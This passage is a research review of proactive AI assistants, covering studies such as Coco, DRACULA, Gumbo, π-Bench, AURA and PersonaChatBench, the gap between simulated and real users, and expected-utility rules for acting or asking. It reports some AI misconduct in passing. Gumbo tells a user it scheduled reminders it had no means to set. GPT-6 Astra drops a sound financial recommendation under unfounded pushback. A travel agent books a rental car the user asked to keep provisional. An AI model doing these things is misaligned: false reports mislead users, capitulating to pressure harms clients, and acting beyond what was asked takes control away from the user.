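The closest later work with real users is *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which presented an assistant called Coco in November. Diyi Yang, one of DAWN's developers, also worked on Coco. The assistant watches the user's desktop, stores GUM propositions, decides when to offer help, and adjusts those decisions based on how the user reacts. Unlike in the DAWN study, participants received offers while they were working, so the researchers could observe whether they wanted help at that moment.

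Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues measured its performance with an F1 score, which penalises both unwanted offers and missed opportunities:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of suggestions that users marked with a thumbs-up, *b* is the number they rejected or dismissed, and *c* is the number of times they asked for help when Coco had stayed silent. With five of each, the score would be 0.5. The average score across users rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten people received no suggestions they rated as helpful, but all six received some later.

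Coco's improvement concerns the timing of help more than the need behind it. Shao and colleagues did not compare motives with facts. Every participant used the version that learned from feedback, so some of the rise could have come from people learning what Coco was good for, or asking it for help less often as the novelty wore off. Fewer requests would reduce *c* and raise the score even if the suggestions got no better.

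## What other studies with real and simulated users show

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied which help people wanted, whereas Coco's week of use showed whether help came at the right moment. Over five weeks, 19 computer science researchers asked questions of a deep research agent, which searches for scientific papers and writes a report on them. Before writing, the agent proposed about eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. The participants ticked the actions they wanted, then read the report and judged whether the agent had carried them out well.

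This produced 8,103 choices, and the researchers picked roughly two-thirds of the proposed actions. The agent was better at carrying out actions than at proposing ones that people wanted. People rejected an action because of the system's limitations in only 19 cases.

The most common complaint, made 397 times, was that an action narrowed the search too much. Other actions were off-topic, focused on the wrong aspect or added more than the researcher needed. One researcher turned down a benchmark comparison because they wanted to know how to implement a method, and the agent had not inferred this from their question.

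### Predicting people's choices

The team then tested whether a language model could predict which actions each researcher had picked. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the chosen actions and one for the rejected ones. The score for chosen actions uses the same formula as Coco's, where *a* is the number of actions the model correctly predicted a researcher would choose, *b* is the number it wrongly predicted they would choose, and *c* is the number of chosen actions it missed.

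Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for chosen and rejected actions, matters here because people chose 68% of the actions in the test set. A model that always predicted "chosen" would be right 68% of the time, with an F1 of 0.81 for chosen actions. But its F1 for rejected actions would be zero, so its macro-F1 would be about 0.4. Random guessing had a macro-F1 of 0.497.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Macro-F1 |
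|---|---|
| Past choices by all the researchers | 0.614 |
| Five rules the researcher wrote about their ideal system | 0.603 |
| Five rules a model inferred from the researcher's past choices | 0.631 |
| The researcher's own past choices | 0.683 |
| The researcher's own past choices and papers they had selected | 0.582 |

The standard errors are about 0.02, so the gain from 0.614 to 0.683 is probably real. An equally small sample of everybody's choices scored 0.600, so giving the model less to read doesn't explain the gain.

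People's past choices predicted their later ones better than either their own descriptions of what they wanted or the inferred rules. Summarising the choices as rules therefore seems to have lost useful information. A behaviour lattice also replaces records with general statements, though its insights concern motives and there are more than five of them. An agent may do better with access to the original choices as well as the interpretation. The researchers' choices were more deliberate than most computer use, which makes them better evidence of what people want.

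In a follow-up, 18 of the researchers wrote ten new questions each. For every question, GPT-4.1 proposed four actions from each of four kinds of information:

| Basis for the proposed actions | Share chosen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's past choices | 85.7% | 83.0% to 88.4% |
| The question alone | 81.7% | 78.7% to 84.7% |
| The researcher's stated preferences | 74.1% | 70.7% to 77.5% |
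| The researcher's selected papers | 68.2% | 64.6% to 71.8% |

Past choices clearly beat the other two kinds of personal information. But an agent given only the question, with no personal information, already did well, and past choices beat it by only 4 points. If the two sets of choices were independent, that difference would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

The personal proposals did add variety, since only 12.1% overlapped with the generic ones. One combined a researcher's liking for comparison tables with an interest in benchmarks. But people could tick as many actions as they wanted, so a high selection rate doesn't show that an action was among the most valuable.

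### The same choices five months later

Five months after the first study, 18 of the researchers went back to four of their questions and chose again. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a macro-F1 of only 0.672. GPT-5 predicted the original choices about as well, scoring 0.664 on the same questions.

Some of the changes had clear reasons. One researcher had wanted a new interpretation of why language models make things up, but was now "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had asked for definitions of fall detection to suit the report's audience, but no longer needed them when reading the report for themselves.

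A model could score above 0.672, because GPT-5 had choices from the original period and could sometimes predict those better than the person's later self. Individual people's scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, although each is based on only about 32 actions. GPT-5 did poorly on some of the most consistent people, so it still had room to improve.

For an agent like DAWN, this means an accurate inference can become out of date without the person's character changing. The researcher with the fall-detection report may always prefer definitions in reports for an audience and never in reports for themselves. A stored preference would need to include that condition, and the agent would still have to find out who would read the report.

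### Gumbo's suggestions in daily use

Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, made suggestions based on what was on people's screens. In the five-person field study, Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to rate the suggestions after four days. Participants gave 25% of them 6 or 7 out of 7, which the paper calls strong or excellent. They labelled 20.69% as on track but failed in execution.

Every participant was excited about at least one of Gumbo's suggestions. For someone moving across the country, Gumbo scheduled the move by working back from the move-in date and found moving services. It took account of the budget and the roommate, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. For another participant, whose user model included that they enjoyed planning trips, Gumbo offered a few honeymoon ideas, though it could have produced a full itinerary. A full itinerary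 would have completed more of the task but taken away the part the participant liked.

Gumbo's failures were often practical. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, but it had no access to notifications. It also suggested things that people had already done or were about to finish. Another failure had a benefit that a score for execution would not capture. Gumbo tried to connect a podcast with a participant's research, and the participant called the connections "total garbage". But the attempt finally got them to listen to the podcast, and they spent hours working on it afterwards.

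Without a comparison assistant, the study can't show how much the user model contributed. The 25% also can't be compared with DAWN's share of high ratings, because DAWN's participants answered a narrower question about underlying needs.

*Omakase* (2026) describes three versions of a proactive research assistant, developed over 15 months and each tested with users. People wanted the assistant to infer the state of a project from their existing documents, and preferred specific suggestions to long reports. They rated the final version's suggestions as significantly more actionable, relevant and timely than the top sections of a deep research report, which took similar effort to read. Some suggestions came from tasks users might not have thought of themselves. The suggestions and the report also differed in format, so the result supports short, project-specific advice more than any particular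 method of inferring needs.

### What automated judges missed

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models to play the users and judge the results. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two included studies of real end users.

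They tested the shortcut on MyScholarQA, the research agent they later used for DRACULA. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes actions and writes a report. For the automated test, they grouped published papers by first author and treated each group as a user. A language model given each user's papers chose the personalised actions over generic ones more than 90% of the time.

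Real people favoured the personalised actions less than the automated judge did. In a small early study, five users liked personalised and generic actions about equally, at around 60%. In DRACULA, people chose actions based on their papers less often than generic ones. The judge could probably detect that an action matched a person's papers, but people did not necessarily want the actions that matched.

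The team then interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the system. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. From the rest, the team identified nine common problems that its automated measures had missed:

| Output | Problems and their share of the complaints |
|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms or details for the user's field (27.6%); a claim too broad for the evidence (17.9%); a general convention of the field presented as personal (12.8%); a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" (12.2%) |
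| Proposed actions | Too narrow (43.8%); too far from the question (23.6%) |
| Report | Too vague (38.0%); wrong style or format (25.3%); part of an action ignored (22.8%) |

The team tested whether language models could find these problems when told what to look for. They gave four models a definition of each problem, six examples and the same material the users had seen. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, and no model did significantly better than the two-thirds accuracy it would get by always answering "liked".

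A judge trained on more examples might succeed, but some complaints depended on facts about the user that the material didn't contain. For example, a statement in a profile could be accurate but unimportant to the user.

### Hidden requirements in π-Bench

One advantage of simulated users is that researchers know what each user needs and can check whether the agent found it. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests nine models this way on 100 tasks. Its simulated users are a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each has 20 sessions with the agent, which keeps its files between sessions.

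A session starts with a short request that leaves out several requirements. If the agent meets one without being told, the benchmark marks it "completed". If the agent asks a question that brings it out, the benchmark marks it "inferred". Otherwise the simulated user eventually supplies the requirement, and the benchmark marks it "provided". The *proactivity* score is

(completed + inferred) / all hidden requirements

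A separate *completeness* score measures the share of items on a checklist for the finished work that the agent satisfied.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | 63.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
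| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the scores describe the spring of 2026. The difference between the two measures is more informative than the ranking. Kimi K2.5 did fairly good work once it had the missing requirements, but the user had to supply more than half of them. On legal handovers, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness but only 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document but tended to overlook missing materials, obstacles and follow-up work.

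Earlier sessions helped the agents anticipate requirements. The benchmark includes groups of related tasks, and its developers tested three models on the last task of each group with the earlier sessions removed. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, while completeness fell by only 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity dropped from 78.5% to 64.9%.

π-Bench's hidden requirements are easier to recover than motives. Its designers made sure that the agent could find every one in earlier sessions or files, or by asking. Many are details or preferences, such as a file format or naming convention from an earlier session. An agent could score well by remembering these and asking good questions, without any theory of why the user behaves as they do.

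### When inferring intent made AURA worse

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of unstated need. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA has a language model list what the user might want beyond the literal answer, then score the gap between the two from 0 to 1. The score limits how many facts the agent may look up. For example, a score below 0.2 allows none, and a score of 0.6 allows three. In the Lin Wei example, the agent stopped after two, when it found that she was busy.

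The main test of AURA used 100 questions in a simulated town with five characters. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the hidden need. AURA scored 0.804. An agent that could look things up but had no step for inferring intent scored 0.733, and one that answered from the visible scene alone scored 0.223.

The benefit varied by type of need:

| Hidden need | Change from inferring intent |
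|---|---|
| Whether someone is available | +0.29 |
| Whether an action is appropriate | +0.11 |
| Someone's mood | +0.07 |
| What one character believes about another | −0.02 |
| An unstated goal | −0.09 |

The last category is the closest to what DAWN tries to infer, and there the extra step did significant harm. In one failure, AURA used all its lookups on a single character and missed what the user wanted to know. More generally, the model's suggestions about where to look were sometimes worse than a fixed order. A simpler version that kept the limit on lookups but ignored the suggestions scored 0.827, better than the full system.

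AURA therefore did well at recognising that a question might reflect an unstated need, but less well at working out what to look up. The gap score also did not reliably predict how much looking things up would help. Questions with higher scores tended to benefit less, because the ordinary agent already handled many of them well.

Eight people compared AURA's answers with those from the agent that didn't infer intent. They saw no clear advantage for AURA on three measures and rated it lower for factual accuracy. AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and more of what they added was unsupported by the facts AURA had looked up. The automated score rewarded answers for covering the user's need and did not penalise the extra claims.

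The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that also served as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus showed similar gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce the required format, so the software used simple rules instead. A stronger model might infer unstated goals better, but this test provides no evidence of that.

### Finished tasks and unmet needs

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 much newer models in October. It pairs each of 806 tasks with several simulated users, who might want a hint or a full demonstration, for example. The assistant can't see the description of the user, so it has to learn these preferences from the conversation. The benchmark scores the task separately from the user's needs, giving full credit for a need the assistant meets and half for one it partly meets.

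| Model | Needs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.8 | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.3 | 72.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 79.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.2 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 83.3 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.1 | 74.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.1 | 66.2 |
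| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.9 | 77.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 80.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 79.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 78.9 | 70.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 72.7 | 54.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71.6 | 56.1 |

The needs score averages results across health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. The task score leaves out travel, where recording a choice earns credit even if the user would rather wait.

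In 43.8% of the 4,594 coding conversations that ended with a working program, at least one of the user's needs was still partly or wholly unmet. The share was 22.3% for a simulated professional who wanted detailed, typed code and 66.7% for a user who wanted plain language. In one conversation, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program and a correct worked example, but then wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand.

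When a mathematics student asked for a hint, GPT-6 Luna set up the whole solution, leaving only the final calculation. The student got the right answer but lost the chance to work out the method. In a travel task, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car although the user had asked to keep the choice provisional. It earned full credit for the task but none for meeting the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and got full credit for both.

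But PersonaChatBench defines "needs" more narrowly than DAWN does. It counts a need only after the simulated user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. A high score therefore shows that an assistant responds well to needs that users have stated, which is closer to following instructions than to inferring motives.

In the health results, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for meeting patients' expressed needs but only 41.0 for asking about the relevant medical history. A patient who wants to talk about next steps may not know which symptoms the assistant should have asked about. In finance, an assistant could get full credit for meeting simulated clients' needs while its advice got worse. When one client objected to GPT-6 Astra's recommendation without offering new facts, Astra withdrew it, and its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4.

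The lead that OpenAI's models hold on needs also calls for some caution, because GPT-6 Luna did most of the grading that required a language model. Under this grading, Luna ranked fourth for needs, although it ranked eighteenth for task performance. It may be good at responding to requests, but language models can favour their own writing, so a different judge would help settle the question.

### The gap between simulated and real users

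Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared the results with those from 31 language models in the same roles. Their index of similarity to real users combines behaviour in conversation, the agent's success rate and ratings of its service. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

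The simulators were too cooperative. They tended to give complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and quietly adjusted when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often than it did with real people. Simulators also rated the agent more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would therefore not correct the bias.

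Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that could make hidden needs easier to find. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users described their next action in 23.8% of their messages, compared with 1.3% for people. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated searcher wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Its judgements of which documents were relevant agreed with those of human assessors, but better prompts did not make its behaviour realistic.

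*SWE-Together* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of coding sessions, and chose the simulated one 46% of the time. The 95% confidence interval includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the annotators couldn't reliably tell real users from simulated ones.

Simulated users can each seem realistic and still be too alike as a group. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the range of behaviour in thousands of conversations. A score of zero means two groups behave in the same ways equally often. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. GPT-5.4, among the best of the 24 simulators, differed from real users by 0.248 on coding and 0.479 on writing. Combining simulators with different habits narrowed the gap.

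GPT-5.4 also plays the users in π-Bench, where it is one of the judges and scores highest for proactivity. Experts and other models audited the benchmark's judgements and disagreed with them less than 4% of the time, so the grading seems sound. But these audits cannot show whether real pharmacists or law trainees would have answered the agent's questions as GPT-5.4 did, or left out the same requirements.

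The most trustworthy simulated results come from comparisons that keep the users the same and change one part of the agent. One example is the fall in proactivity when π-Bench removed earlier sessions, since the same simulator played the user in both conditions. Absolute scores and small differences between models are less reliable. A proactivity score of 67%, for instance, does not mean that an agent would anticipate two-thirds of a real person's needs.

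Even perfectly realistic simulated users would have the same limit as DiscoverLLM's, because their designers decide their needs in advance. Developers could run a benchmark on simulated users first, then repeat a random sample of its tasks with people who bring their own work. If the agent that did better with simulated users also served those people better, developers would have some reason to trust the cheaper simulated test for that kind of task.

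## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that has inferred a need still has to decide whether to act on it. A good suggestion can be unwelcome if it interrupts someone who is concentrating, and a wrong guess does more harm if the assistant has already acted on it. Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, makes this decision with a rule from the 1990s.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used a scheduling program called LookOut to discuss how to combine automated help with controls that people operate themselves. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the lead. Horvitz listed poor guesses about users' goals, too little thought about drawbacks and benefits, and bad timing among the main problems with automated assistants.

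### The expected-utility rule

The rule uses four numbers:

- *P* is the probability that the user wants the help. In Gumbo, a language model estimates it from the user's GUM propositions.
- *B* is the benefit of help that the user wants.
- *F* is the cost of help that the user doesn't want.
- *M* is the cost of staying silent when the user did want help.

If the user doesn't want help and the assistant stays silent, nothing is gained or lost. The expected values of the two choices are therefore:

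acting: *P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

staying silent: −*P* × *M*

The assistant should act when the first value is larger. Moving everything that contains *P* to one side gives:

*P* × (*B* + *F* + *M*) > *F*

*P* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*)

In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, Gumbo detects a wedding invitation and could suggest searching for somewhere to rent a suit. Suppose that *B* is 6, *F* is 3 and *M* is 1. The threshold is 3/10, so Gumbo should show the suggestion if the chance that the user wants it is more than 30%. At 50%, the expected value of acting is 1.5 and that of staying silent is −0.5.

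Now suppose the assistant would order the suit from a shop that gives no refunds. The benefit might be the same, but an unwanted order does far more harm than an unwanted search result. If *F* is 63, the threshold becomes 63/70, or 0.9. At 50%, acting is now worth −28.5. The evidence about what the user wants hasn't changed, but it is no longer strong enough, so an action that is hard to reverse needs better evidence than one the user can ignore.

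Gumbo's threshold can never be that high. Its language model scores *B*, *F* and *M* from 1 to 10, so the highest possible threshold is 10/12, or about 0.83. Gumbo instead has a separate rule for irreversible actions, which is to carry out a suggestion only if it has no irreversible side effects. For example, it can look for rental shops but should not place an order. This rule is cruder than a high threshold, but it doesn't depend on the model scoring *F* correctly.

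### Where the rule breaks down

Earlier designers had to work out the benefits and harms of every kind of help before they could use such a rule. Gumbo avoids that work by having the language model estimate them, but nobody checks the estimates against how much interruptions disrupt the user. If the true value of *F* in the first example were 6 and the model scored it as 3, the threshold would be 0.3 when it should be 0.46. Gumbo would then mistakenly show every suggestion between those two values.

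The scores must also share a unit, since the rule adds them. A benefit of 6 should be worth as much as a cost of 6, but the prompt describes each score separately, without an instruction to compare them. The rule may also count one benefit twice, because the model scores both how helpful the assistance would be and how much its absence would hurt if the user needed it. For many suggestions these are the same benefit, and counting it twice makes *B* + *M* too large and the threshold too low.

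Shaikh and colleagues found that the rule still let through too many suggestions. They attribute this to the rule treating each suggestion as independent, although the value of another suggestion depends on how many the user is already looking at. Gumbo generates five suggestions for every new proposition. If each had a 40% chance of being wanted, all five would pass a threshold of 0.3. But if seeing the first raised the penalty for another unwanted suggestion from 3 to 6, the threshold for the second would be 0.46, and the rule would hold it back.

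Gumbo's developers limited it to one suggestion a minute instead of adjusting the costs this way. They used a token bucket, a standard method from computer networking. The limit prevents a flood of suggestions but still allows 480 in an eight-hour day. Because it is fixed, it also takes no account of whether the user is busy.

The rule also compares helping now only with not helping at all, when the best choice is often to wait. Someone may have no use for a reminder at ten o'clock but welcome it at noon. Some of Gumbo's worse suggestions were about things people were about to finish.

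Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, studied the timing of instructions for physical tasks, such as making a badge with a button press, where timing mistakes are easy to see. Their software is meant to give the next instruction as soon as the user finishes a step. An early instruction can cause confusion and errors, while a late one wastes time, so they measured the time saved and applied a strict penalty for speaking too soon. No model or prompting method was clearly best, and the team concluded that the models need to improve a lot before tests with users would be realistic.

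One of their methods queried a model every second. At that rate, an assistant makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so even 99% accuracy could mean 36 mistimed interruptions an hour, and few people would keep such an assistant switched on.

### How Coco learns from reactions

Coco, the desktop assistant from the week-long study discussed earlier, learns from what users do and doesn't need a score for every downside. Its Observer Agent looks at recent screenshots and writes down what the user is doing, what they probably want, and whether to offer help. An offer starts as a small pop-up with a short description and a "Help me with this" button. The user sees the full suggestion only after clicking.

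Shao and colleagues treat Coco's decision to make an offer as correct if the user engages with the offer, and as wrong if the user rejects or ignores it. If Coco learned only from these reactions, it could avoid rejection by rarely offering anything, and would then have even fewer reactions to learn from.

Coco therefore also looks for help it should have offered. A language model reviews the record for signs that the user repeated the same operation, got stuck or turned to an AI tool. It must find at least three observations as evidence of a missed opportunity, and then identify the earliest moment when Coco could have recognised the need without knowing what happened next. As Shao and colleagues acknowledge, these missed opportunities are guesses about what the user would have wanted, but Coco can test them by offering help in a similar situation later.

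The model then rewrites the wrong decisions as corrected examples. Coco can use these either to adjust the model's weights or to edit a list of plain-language rules in its prompt. The study used the list. One author's own copy shows how such rules develop:

| Day | What Coco had learned |
|---|---|
| 2 | A visible "TODO" often means help is welcome, and technical output often means it isn't |
| 5 | Help when the user is filling in a "TODO", but stay silent when they are scrolling through or checking the document |
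| 7 | Help to write missing material, but let the user add verified content themselves |

The later rules come much closer to a useful description of when this person wants help, and none of them requires a theory about the person's character.

In the week-long study, where the average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, the labels came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, ignored or dismissed pop-ups, and requests for help after Coco had stayed silent. These are reactions during real work, which is a considerable strength. But someone who was looking away when the pop-up disappeared would count as having rejected it. The study probably also undercounts the times Coco should have helped, because people may want help without thinking to ask for it. The training data count any engagement as success, whereas the F1 score counts only a thumbs-up as success, so a suggestion that someone opened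 but didn't rate seems not to count in the score.

F1 also weights an unwanted offer the same as a missed one. That may be reasonable for a pop-up, but it would be a poor guide for an assistant that places orders. And F1 does not count correct silence, which matters a lot in Coco's other test.

For that test, Shao and colleagues used recordings of computer tasks and had a language model decide when each of four simulated users would want help. The table compares the small model from the user study before and after it learned from examples. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what an assistant would score if it offered help at every moment.

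| Simulated user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes to delegate whole subtasks | 192 of 237 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Likes to automate repetitive work | 100 of 239 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 30 of 239 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Wants to learn | 10 of 285 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

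Coco's average F1 score is only slightly better than the score from always offering help. Coco was right at 78% of moments, compared with about 35% for constant offers, but F1 reflects little of that difference. Much of Coco's improvement came from offering help more often, including at 25% of the moments when nobody needed it, up from 5%. The two simulated users who wanted little help gained almost nothing.

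These results may not apply to the study's participants, who were real people, but a similar shift could explain part of their higher scores. Six of the ten had an F1 of zero on the first day, which can mean either that Coco made only unwelcome offers or that it made none. Publishing the number of unwanted offers per hour alongside F1 would show which happened.

One participant's experience suggests a better measure of success. Coco offered to write quiz questions while the participant was learning new material. She liked this enough to repeat it, and over the following days Coco got better at recognising when she wanted it.

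### When people turn to AI

For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly from students, and identified when people turned to an AI tool. About a quarter of the 28,528 recorded events involved one. The researchers then gave models the five minutes of activity before such a moment, or before a similar moment when the user had not turned to AI, and asked whether the user needed help.

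The models predicted AI use far too often. GPT-4o-mini detected 96.2% of the moments when people used AI, but only 52.7% of its positive predictions were correct. The most accurate model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, detected 81.1%, and 60.8% of its positive predictions were correct. The figures imply that people used AI in about half of the test moments, so a model that always predicted AI use would be right about half the time.

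People need help less often in ordinary work. If they wanted help at a quarter of moments and DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors at the same rates, only about 34% of its offers would be welcome. That barely exceeds the 30% threshold for a suggestion that causes little disruption if unwanted. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult comparison moments, and newer models may do better.

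Training on real behaviour helped considerably. A small Llama model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% with the same number of synthetic ones. One difference between the two kinds of data is timing. People used AI in bursts, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. Tang and colleagues measured this with:

burstiness = (*s* − *m*) / (*s* + *m*)

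where *m* is the average gap between uses and *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps. Uses at random times would score about 0 and perfectly regular ones −1. People scored 0.787, which means the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap. When a language model decided at which of the same moments to use AI, the score was only 0.166.

A fixed limit of one suggestion a minute works poorly when users need help in bursts. It could block several useful suggestions during a difficult 15 minutes, then allow dozens during a quiet afternoon. An assistant could instead raise its threshold for making suggestions after each rejection and lower it when the user accepts help or asks for more.

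Even so, nobody interrupted the people in these recordings, so the recordings show when they went looking for AI but not how much an offer of help would have disrupted them. Someone who opens ChatGPT at 3:10 might have been glad of an offer at 3:09, or might have wanted another minute to think. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people needed extra effort to get back into their work after badly timed interruptions. Andrist and colleagues cite studies of proactive coding tools that weigh efficiency against disruption.

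### Asking as a third choice

When an assistant is unsure, it can also ask. Horvitz (2007) later described assistants that weigh action against inaction and also consider pausing to learn more, through dialogue or further sensing. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

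value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

In the suit example, suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants the help, and the user answers truthfully. The assistant acts and gains *B* if the answer is yes, and does nothing if it is no. Asking is therefore worth *P* × *B*, before subtracting the trouble of answering.

| Cost of unwanted help | Chance that help is wanted | Act now | Stay silent | Ask first | Value of the question |
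|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 5.1 | −0.9 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 63 | 50% | −28.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 63 | 90% | −0.9 | −0.9 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The assistant should ask if the burden of answering is smaller than the figure in the last column. When unwanted help would do little harm and the assistant is 90% sure, a question is hardly worth the interruption. When unwanted help would do a lot of harm, a question at the same confidence is more valuable than in any other row, because the assistant is exactly at its threshold and what it does depends on the answer.

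An assistant doesn't need to ask a question if every likely answer would lead to the same action. For example, the doctoral student preparing for her committee might have been nervous or short of time. If the assistant would offer practice questions either way, it has no reason to ask which. But if an outline would help her more when she was short of time, a short question could keep the assistant from offering the wrong help.

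The calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. Someone who hasn't yet decided what they want may learn more from seeing two drafts.

A proposal that needs approval is the simplest kind of question. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits its assistant into two parts. One part can read the user's apps but not change anything, and it either waits or proposes a plan. If the user accepts, the other part gets the tools to carry the plan out. Under the expected-utility rule, the offer has a low *F*, and the user's acceptance raises *P* enough to justify an action with a high *F*.

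### What history can reveal

An assistant that asks about everything saves its user little work. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tell which details they should work out for themselves. It gave them 130 tasks, each with something left out, for a simulated iPhone user with 3,051 past events across 26 apps. The agents could read the whole history and ask the user questions. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user.

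In one task, the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." The agent can find the restaurant in past reservations, but it has to ask what time to book and how many people are coming. The designers made every missing detail either something the agent could look up or something it had to ask about, and tried to choose answers that an agent couldn't get right by accepting an app's default.

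| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Correct details: available from history | Correct details: only the user knew | Share of necessary questions asked | Share of questions that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
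| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Every agent struggled most with details that only the user knew, not with operating the phone, and none asked even half of the necessary questions. Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions but got fewer than half of the tasks entirely right.

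Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. In its reasoning, Qwen 3.8-27B often mentioned the option of asking, then guessed. In other cases, the agent never noticed that there was a choice. One agent that had to book a round trip accepted the dates the app had already filled in. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so they seem to respond better to an obvious obstacle than to missing information.

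Giving the agents more history did not solve this. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen 3.8-27B's score on details available from history rose from 35% to 63%, and the full history added nothing more. But with the full history, Qwen asked only 21.2% of the necessary questions, compared with 33.6% with no history. A detailed model of the user may make an agent too confident about things missing from that model.

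The researchers then made two agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully correct | 39.2% → 53.8% | 26.2% → 35.4% |
| Share of necessary questions asked | 25.7% → 85.0% | 21.2% → 69.0% |
| Share of questions that were necessary | 60.4% → 42.5% | 70.6% → 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 → 1.37 | 0.21 → 0.84 |

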